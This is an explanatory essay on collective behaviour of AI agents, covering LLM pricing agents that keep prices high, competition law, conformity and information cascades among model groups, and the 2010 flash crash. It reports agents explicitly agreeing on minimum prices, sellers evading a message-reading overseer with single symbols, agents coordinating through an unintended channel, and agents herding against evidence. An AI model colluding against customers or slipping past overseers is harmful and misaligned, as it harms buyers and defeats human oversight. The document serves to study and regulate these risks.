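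The instruction to prefer earlier profit had almost no effect on prices, although it lowers the discount factor, which should make undercutting more attractive. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The instruction also didn't specify a discount factor, so an agent could follow it and still be patient enough to keep prices high.

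### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues used the agents' plans to test why the agents kept prices high. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also changed the plans. They reset the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again.

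Over 3,024 such trials, the agents charged 0.039 more than they had originally, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. When the researchers instead replaced the insights with a sentence about undercutting, the price fell by 0.038, so the content of the plan matters, not just the erasure. The inserted warning had a smaller effect on agents with the profitability prompt. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

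The agents therefore act partly on an expectation about their competitor. It is less clear whether that expectation is correct. When a competitor had charged 10 cents less in the previous round, a seller charged only about 1 cent less under the profitability prompt and about a fifth of a cent less under the other prompt. Fish and colleagues see a pattern of reward and punishment in these figures, but a response of 1 cent would hardly deter a competitor from cutting its price. A large, deliberate price cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the small price changes in these records.

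Undercutting also went mostly unpunished in other experiments. In Lee's mixed markets, once prices had settled, Google's Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent charged the highest allowed price in each of the last 100 rounds, even though its competitor priced one step lower in a third of them and took every customer each time. The competitor earned 66% of the profit.

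High prices can last in such markets because sellers overestimate how strongly competitors will react to a price cut. This would differ from the equilibrium in the theory, where the threat of retaliation is real, and from the poor learning in the objection to Calvano and colleagues, which involves no expectations. It would also fall short of shared understanding, because the sellers' expectations are wrong. A seller that worked out how little its competitor reacts could keep undercutting it slightly.

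### More sellers and different models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as sellers. The researchers told the agents to be patient, with a target discount factor of 0.95, and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

| Sellers | Discount factor needed for identical products | Price above the competitive level |
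|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

Under the theoretical condition, a discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain a high price among up to 20 sellers of identical products. Five sellers therefore had enough incentive to hold a high price, but they never settled on one, whereas groups of three easily found a common price. In their written reasoning, the five sellers often worried about being undercut. The surprising rise from two sellers to three may reflect a wider gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which by Lee's calculations grows with the number of sellers in this type of market.

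The choice of model matters at least as much. Lee ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, 20 times each, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Sellers running Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing offers, those running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and those running DeepSeek's model captured 24%. Sellers running GPT-5-nano captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

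Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini gained less from its high prices than DeepSeek and Claude did, because they charged a few cents less, took more of the customers and earned more. When Fish and colleagues gave competing sellers their two different prompts, the more aggressive seller also earned more.

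Keppo and colleagues found a larger effect when the agents differed in more fundamental ways. A patient agent charged about 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, when it faced an agent that cared only about immediate profit, and 2% to 8% above when it faced a Q-learning program. Against a smaller model of the same type, however, the price was still 21% above the competitive level. The two models took longer to settle, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

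### What the sellers can see

An operator can also change the outcome without changing the model. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, two agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices charged close to the monopoly price. Hiding the competitor's price roughly halved the price index, a version of the profit index that uses prices, and so did replacing the record with a summary. The index fell to 0.13 when the researchers made both changes, had the agent choose a range of prices with a probability for each, and let it revise these choices only every 50 rounds.

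This resembles the check of keeping the game fixed and changing what agents know about each other. When agents had full records and could see each other's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the competitor. When they had only summaries and prices were hidden, 3–6% did, and the notes were mostly about which prices had sold well. The high prices in this experiment therefore depended on agents watching each other, which copies would not need to do if they merely had the same favourite price. The size of each effect is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and individual runs varied widely.

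Customers can lose a lot when agents set prices. In a market for identical products, customers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade when the agents had full records, and 95% when the agents had only summaries of their own results and revised their prices in blocks.

Hiding prices does not always protect customers, though. In a single run, an agent that could not see its competitor's price noticed that it still made sales after raising its own. It followed the competitor's price increases, and prices averaged 0.26, compared with about 0.11 under competition and a limit of 0.36.

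### Sellers that can talk

Sellers that can exchange messages can coordinate without inferring anything from prices. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

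Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching does not prove it, because sellers with equal costs and the same product would also charge the same price under perfect competition. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the price was above the wholesale cost, which Anthropic does not report. Copies of one model may also choose the same price simply because they are alike.

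That similarity can also break an agreement. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at once, which badly reduced their rewards.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) measured how much sellers benefit from communicating. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid reaches an asking price. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. All the agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4.1. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and each agent could make at most one trade per round.

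| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they did not earn more. The averages suggest that they made very roughly 43 of a possible 150 trades per session, compared with 79 for sellers that couldn't talk. Their higher prices probably lost them many sales. The difference in profit could still be due to chance, since the 95% interval for sellers that couldn't talk runs from $385 to $919.

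Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, all ten could trade at any price from $80 to $100. A price of $96 is bad for buyers but not in itself evidence of collusion.

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. The sellers knew about it and risked losing their licences. If it found strong evidence of collusion, it limited them to five characters per message, but some kept communicating with single symbols such as a downward arrow. Prices still fell. But when the chief executive threatened in a message to shut down agents with poor profit margins, prices rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. The message also announced a score based on each agent's average trade price, so a seller could have refused low bids without considering the others.

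### Agents that plan to collude and agents that do

An overseer that only reads messages will miss collusion that leaves no trace in them, and may punish agents for talk of colluding that they never act on. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured talk and action separately. Its agents worked together on tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients, rather than setting prices. The researchers gave two agents in some groups a secret channel and compared the results with groups that had none. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, while a separate calculation measured whether the two agents' actions favoured them over the rest of the group.

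| Pair with a secret channel | Models whose actions favoured the pair more | Models whose talk scored at least 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Told to maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being instructed to. The first row only weakly supports this, because its count includes any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more of 19 models would show an increase about a third of the time. The increase in 15 of 19 models when agents had instructions is much harder to attribute to chance.

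Across the 19 models, the correlation between how much a model talked about colluding and how much its actions favoured the pair was slightly negative, at −0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them, though both figures are too small to establish a trend. Some agents engaged in what is described as "collusion on paper", planning to collude in their messages but then often acting cooperatively. A pair may lack the power to carry out its plan. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims much more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments.

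In a market, unlike in these tasks, a seller can raise its price without anyone's permission. Still, an investigator who reads only the agents' messages or only their prices would miss part of what they do.

### Evidence from real markets

Most field studies concern older pricing software. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests the software did more than help each station judge its own customers better, since that should have raised margins even with one adopter. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced, so they may have misclassified some stations.

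Musolff (2022) found patterns of automatic repricing on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. But Brown and MacKay (2023) show that prices can also rise for all sellers because some have faster pricing technology than others. A slower seller has less reason to cut its price because it knows a faster one will respond immediately. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

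Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced enough public data to be useful. The laboratory experiments leave out much of what these sellers face, including changing costs, new competitors and managers who can overrule the software. They show that language models can keep prices high in simple markets, but they don't measure how much, if at all, airline passengers overpay.

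### Why the law looks for an agreement

A petrol station that sees the station across the road raise its price may raise its own. A law against this would have to order the owner to ignore a public sign, or have a court decide what the competitive price would be. A ban on *agreeing* with competitors is much easier for firms to obey and easier for courts to enforce. Competition law therefore mostly prohibits agreements and leaves high prices alone if each firm reached them independently.

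The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, applied this distinction to software in March 2026. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which algorithms can be involved, following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

- Firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to do it.
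- Competitors pass sensitive information to each other through a shared algorithm or data provider.
- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably to the others, for example by following a price leader and punishing price cuts.
- Advanced AI systems that aim for the highest profit learn to coordinate, although no person intended it.

The poster sellers' conduct is clearly illegal, and sharing information through a third party can be illegal too. In the other two cases, the UK prohibition applies only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice", which means knowing cooperation without an actual agreement. The prohibition probably wouldn't cover the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, because each responds only to prices it can see.

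An agreement on minimum prices like the one in Anthropic's game would be much closer to a conventional cartel, except that no human made it. Courts would have to decide whether an agent's agreement counts as its owner's. Prosecutors have indicated they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

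The CMA can also use a market investigation to act against harmful coordination without having to establish whether the firms reached a common understanding.

### How regulators and legislators have responded

The CMA reduces penalties for firms that report a cartel they belong to, and it has widened this leniency policy to cover sensitive information exchanged through a shared algorithm. It pays informants up to £250,000 and can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover. It also advises firms to test how the wording of prompts affects their pricing software, and to consider explicitly instructing the software not to collude.

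Testing prompts makes sense because a few words in the prompt changed prices substantially in experiments by Fish and colleagues. Asking the model how it would behave can't replace these tests. ChatGPT's reply to the researchers was that it would not help a seller collude, but agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high without being instructed to.

Evidence is mixed on whether explicit bans on collusion work. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. Few firms would accept such an overcorrection. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), described by Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. The two experiments used different models and markets, so a firm would have to test a ban in its own system.

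In the United States, the main case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software relied on private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

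Keppo and colleagues cite one of their experiments in support of this approach. When one of two DeepSeek agents could not see its competitor's past prices, the price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. With GPT-5-mini, the effect was proportionally smaller, from 57% to 42%. The comparison with RealPage is also loose, because the experiment hid prices that sellers in many markets can already see. A ban on sharing private data would not affect two online shops that read each other's websites.

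California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

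Two shops whose agents run on the same public model might be using a common pricing algorithm in this sense. Even so, the shops probably would not have broken California's law if their agents reached a high price without communicating, with no agreement between the shops and no coercion. In Britain, the CMA could at least open a market investigation into them.

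## Groups that agree on the wrong answer

A group of agents looking for a correct answer can agree on a wrong one even when every member has useful evidence and reasons well. Unlike sellers, who can profit by matching each other's prices, these agents gain nothing by agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Agents that choose in turn

An *information cascade* begins when an agent does best to copy earlier agents' choices, regardless of its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that agents in such cascades often copy the wrong choice.

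Suppose a program has crashed, and the cause is equally likely to be change A or change B. Agents take turns blaming one of the changes. Each agent runs its own test, which points to the real cause 70% of the time. Each agent can also see which change earlier agents blamed, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent goes with its own test. The real cause is A, but the first two tests happen to point to B.

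| Agent | Own test | What the agent can work out | Blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | One test for B | B |
| 2 | B | Two tests for B | B |
| 3 | A | Two tests for B, one for A | B |
| 4 | A | Agent 3 would have blamed B whatever its test showed, so still two tests to one | B |

Every later agent is in the same position as agent 4, so a hundred agents would blame B on the evidence of two tests, even if the next 96 tests all pointed to A.

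The first two tests both point to the real cause with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both point to the wrong one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents start afresh. The chance that a cascade is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2} \approx 0.155.$$

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. A larger group is more likely to fall into a cascade (98.7% of groups have done so after ten agents), but its answer is no more accurate. On average, the cascade starts after 3.4 agents, and later tests do not affect anyone's choice.

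Each agent in this example correctly works out what the earlier choices reveal, and agent 3 is right to blame B, since its evidence makes B 70% likely to be at fault. But later agents can't tell from agent 3's choice what its test showed. A group can therefore cascade to the wrong answer even when its agents have a shared understanding.

### Voting before seeing other answers

A simultaneous vote avoids this problem because every test counts. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that each test is right 70% of the time and that errors are independent.

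| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One agent | 30% |
| Agents choose in turn and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced | 24.7% |
| Agents choose in turn and use their own test if the evidence is balanced | 15.5% |
| Vote of five | 16.3% |
| Vote of nine | 9.9% |
| Vote of 25 | 1.7% |
| Nine agents choose without seeing other answers, then the rest choose in turn | 6.3% |

A hundred agents choosing in turn are thus about as reliable as a vote of five. The original model uses the coin toss, so the second agent's choice is weaker evidence of what its test showed. The last arrangement does better than a vote of nine because later agents follow a clear result but still use their own tests when the vote splits 5–4.

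All these voting figures hold only if the voters make mistakes independently. If nine copies of one model misread the same error log in the same way, their vote is no more accurate than one copy's answer.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) discusses other ways to keep early choices from dominating. If agents published their test results as well as their choices, a large group would almost surely settle on the right answer. The order in which agents choose also matters. If the first agent's test is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, all the later agents defer to it, and the group's error rate is just under 30%. To beat the 15.5% error rate of an ordinary cascade, the first agent would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time. A developer who lets the strongest model answer first could therefore make the group less accurate.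 Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most senior from swaying the rest.

A cascade among careful reasoners is also easy to break. If agent 3 published its test result, agent 4 would know of two tests pointing to B and two pointing to A, including its own, and would blame A.

### Agents that see what is popular

Language models may not weigh earlier choices so carefully. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 168,480 agents running 13 models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

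For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices. Eight separate populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and eight more also saw the songs ranked by that number.

Populations running the same model made different songs popular when agents saw the counts, whereas random halves of a population recommended the songs in almost the same proportions when agents did not see them. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and of all 13 when they also saw the ranking.

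To measure how far a population departed from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is song *i*'s share of recommendations when agents see the counts and $q_i$ is its share when they don't. The models' average was about nine times the human figure with counts alone, and four times with the ranking. This doesn't mean that the shares moved nine times as far. If two songs are equally popular at first, a move to 60–40 scores 0.02 and a move to 80–20 scores 0.19, so a shift three times as large has a score about nine times as high.

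Human populations also corrected themselves more reliably than populations of language models. In 15 of the 16 human populations, choices matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the language models, the match improved in some populations and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero when songs were ranked.

One possible reason is that the models treat every recommendation as independent evidence. In the crash example, 99 agents blaming B provide only as much evidence as two tests, which justify 84% confidence. An agent that counted them as 99 independent tests would be practically certain, and its own test would never change its answer. The experiment did not check whether the models make this mistake.

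More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were ranked. The human comparison is only rough, since people in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. The experiment shows that visible popularity can override independent judgement, but it doesn't measure how often this leads to a factual error, because there is no correct answer about which song is best.

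### A thousand agents and two letters

In August 2026, Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reported on an experiment where agents had even less to go on. The study behind the headline is by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and a version of it appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. It tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families as follows:

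1. Half of the agents start out supporting the letter k and half the letter z.
2. The program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, with the letter that each supports.
3. The agent replies with the letter it wants to support.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until everyone agrees or time runs out.

The agents have no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. One wording of the prompt refers to the other agents as "your friends", which might encourage conformity, but the more advanced models behaved much the same under other wordings.

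De Marzo and colleagues describe the balance of opinion with a number *m*, the share supporting k minus the share supporting z. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent picks k is close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

The *majority force*, *β*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The formula that contains *β* also describes how each atom in a magnet tends to line up with the rest.

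Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so *m* = 0.2. At *β* = 0.5, an agent picks k only 55% of the time and the majority shrinks, while at *β* = 3 it picks k 77% of the time and the majority grows. In general, a small majority shrinks when *β* is below 1 and grows when *β* is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger force, because agents occasionally pick the other letter. When everyone supports k, an agent still picks z with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of *N* agents then has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters each time all its members have chosen once. This is less than one only if

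$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also falls as the group grows, which makes it even harder for large groups to agree. De Marzo and colleagues found no similar decline when models only had to count items in longer lists.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. The table shows the estimated group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely.

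| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

There is little evidence for groups of 1,000 agents. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at that size comes from one run, and Claude's position is based on its measured majority force. The study compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, but reading a list of letters is much easier than maintaining a relationship. The agreement also doesn't require any shared understanding, since agents that followed the formula mechanically would produce the same result.

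### Majorities that override a preference

Following the majority does no harm when the choice is between two letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Agents often lean towards one opinion in such a pair, so the formula gains a term for that preference, *h*:

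$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}.$$

In a large group with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, each agent picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. A group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% support for that opinion. But if the group starts with 94% support for the *other* opinion, each agent picks the one it prefers only about 6% of the time, so the group stays where it is.

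When groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first from an even start, but almost always on the second if 90% had supported it at the beginning. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they always returned to renewable energy. The researchers calculated that a group could get stuck on the option it didn't prefer for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

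De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "misaligned", meaning only that a group has settled against its members' own leaning, which need not be harmful or false. Most groups that started evenly split would not reach such an outcome on their own. Stubborn agents could push a group into one and then leave, though in the main example this took 35 stubborn agents alongside 50 ordinary ones.

### A majority that is plainly wrong

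A stronger test uses a question that every agent can answer correctly alone. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one ally gave the correct answer.

Results for language models conflict. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models answered three kinds of visual question perfectly when alone. They began to give wrong answers when the prompt showed other participants doing so, especially if it described those participants as "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".

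In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), however, two Llama models followed a unanimous wrong majority in less than 1% of trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also ignored the majority, but conformed when the prompt named the experiment. It may have been reproducing a famous result instead of responding to the other answers, as critics also suspected of models in the naming game. A test of conformity should therefore avoid familiar questions and check whether the model recognises the experiment.

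### A fact that only one agent knows

Agents in a real team usually have different information, so an agent that disagrees with the majority may be the only one with the crucial fact. Psychologists use a task called a *hidden profile* to test how groups handle this. The facts that every member has favour the wrong option, while facts held by individual members favour the right one.

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates with no known weaknesses. All four know that Ana has two strengths. Ben has four, but each agent knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore prefers Ana, by two strengths to one. If they pooled their facts, they would prefer Ben, by four to two. Voting before any discussion protects against cascades, but here it would produce a unanimous vote for Ana. Independent voting helps only if each agent is more likely than not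 to be right alone.

Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests in which groups of four agents discussed two options in hiring, investment or property buying, then voted. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the difficulty of the decision itself doesn't explain the groups' errors.

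Whether the lower scores are worse than chance depends on how Anthropic counted ties. If the better option needed at least three of four votes, agents voting by coin toss would choose it 31% of the time.

The scores also don't show where the discussions went wrong. In studies of human groups, members may never mention what only they know, or may mention it but not insist on it once a consensus has formed. Asking every agent to list its facts would help when facts go unmentioned, but it would help less when the group hears the decisive fact and disregards it.

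### A scout that lies

Groups do better in the hidden-profile test if they take a lone voice seriously, but in Anthropic's other test of trust, an agent does better if it discounts one. This agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. Its information comes from four scouts, scripted programs that each report on part of the world and whose reports overlap. One scout lies about facts that matter to the decision, but nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

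Since the reports overlap, the lies eventually contradict what honest scouts have said. An ideal listener would start ignoring the liar as soon as two others had contradicted it, while a naive one would keep averaging all the reports. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, but the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the ideal listener.

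Telling agents to trust each other more would make a group in the hidden-profile test less likely to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact, but it would also make the listener easier to fool. Telling them to be more sceptical would have the opposite effects.

Suppose one of four agents planning a delivery reports that a bridge is closed. The others should take the report seriously if none of them has been near the bridge, but doubt it if two of them have just crossed it. An agent that gives every lone report the same weight will get one of these cases wrong. Agents need to consider whether the others could have noticed the same thing, and how often the reporter has been right before.

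Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. But each test contains only one of the two problems. A harder test would require the group to tell an honest agent with a decisive fact from a liar.

Anthropic points out that human institutions make this kind of distinction. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. People who lie also risk their reputations, whereas agents that meet once and remember nothing have no reputation to check or protect.

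### Errors in chains and networks

Who hears from whom affects how far a mistake spreads. In the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, each of eight successive rewrites of a news article lost roughly 6% of the remaining facts, so the losses accumulated. If eight agents had each rewritten the original instead, each version should have lost only about 6%, and no agent would have inherited another's errors.

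An error can also multiply in a network. Suppose an agent that sees a false claim from one contact passes it on 10% of the time. If every agent has eight followers, each share leads to 0.8 more on average, and the claim dies out after about five shares. With 12 followers and the same 10% chance, each share leads to 1.2 more, and the claim can spread through the whole network.

However, language models respond to how many of their contacts have done something, rather than to each contact separately. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents on simulated social networks decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. How far a post spread depended on both the network and the post. Measurements of how a single agent responded to different numbers of sharing contacts were enough to predict whether a post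 would spread and how many initial sharers it needed. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced language models with simple formulas fitted to their decisions. The error from treating all the agents as one average agent shrinks as the group grows if every agent reacts to the same group-wide figure, but not necessarily if agents react only to their neighbours. In the experiments with two letters, every agent saw the whole group, so the size limits found there may not apply when each agent hears from only a few others.

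Bad conduct, like false claims, can spread between agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI agents coordinated through an unintended channel in 2026 and cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson also mentions Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce.

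Independent checking can stop an error from passing down a chain, but a checker that reads the group's answer first may just adopt it. The evidence for blind checking is mostly theoretical, such as the drop from 15.5% to 6.3% when nine agents choose before seeing other answers. The song experiment supports blind checking indirectly, since populations that saw no counts produced stable results.

A checker also needs the relevant facts. Heng's extra reviewers did not help when the decisive event was hidden from all of them. In a hidden profile, a checker with only the shared facts would approve the wrong option. A group could have each agent write down its evidence before any discussion, show all the evidence to everyone, and then hold a private vote. This should reduce both cascades and hidden-profile failures, but false evidence would still get through unless someone compared the reports.

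Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. Models from different families can still make the same mistake, so an operator should measure how often the monitor and the agents are wrong on the same cases.

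## Trading programs and sudden market crashes

Agents that exchange no messages can still spread an error if they all respond to the same price. On 6 May 2010, US share prices suddenly fell by 5–6% and recovered almost as quickly, an event now known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

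Programs did much of the trading that day, but none was a language model. They followed fixed rules, and the program that started the largest sale used only one figure, the number of contracts traded in the previous minute.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction of the Flash Crash. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market on the day of the crash. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

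A mutual fund company then set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Officials identified the company to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed. It had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. This time it used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

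| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. The early buyers include high-frequency firms, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | These firms, which have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
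| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. Buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading normally again |

The 9% rule used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But a contract that two firms pass back and forth ten times counts as ten trades. When firms trade 27,000 contracts, the rule calls for selling about 2,400 more, even if those firms have added only 200 to their holdings.

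The program was also not the only large seller. Regulators class traders as fundamental if they were not just trading in and out. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all fundamental sellers together had sold more than 80,000. Fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000. The program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore doesn't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

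The fall spread to shares because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy shares had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Like agents in an information cascade, they took other people's sales as evidence of bad news, but no such news had caused the sales.

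Many of these firms withdrew, and some sell orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

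### Disputes about the cause

In 2015, the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, whom it accused of spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he never intended to carry out. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with millisecond-by-millisecond records of E-mini orders. They found many sell orders far above the current price, as the accusation implied, but such orders had almost no relationship with later price changes. They judge it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and support the regulators' explanation. They can't rule out that some programs reacted to his orders, because the programs' code is not public.

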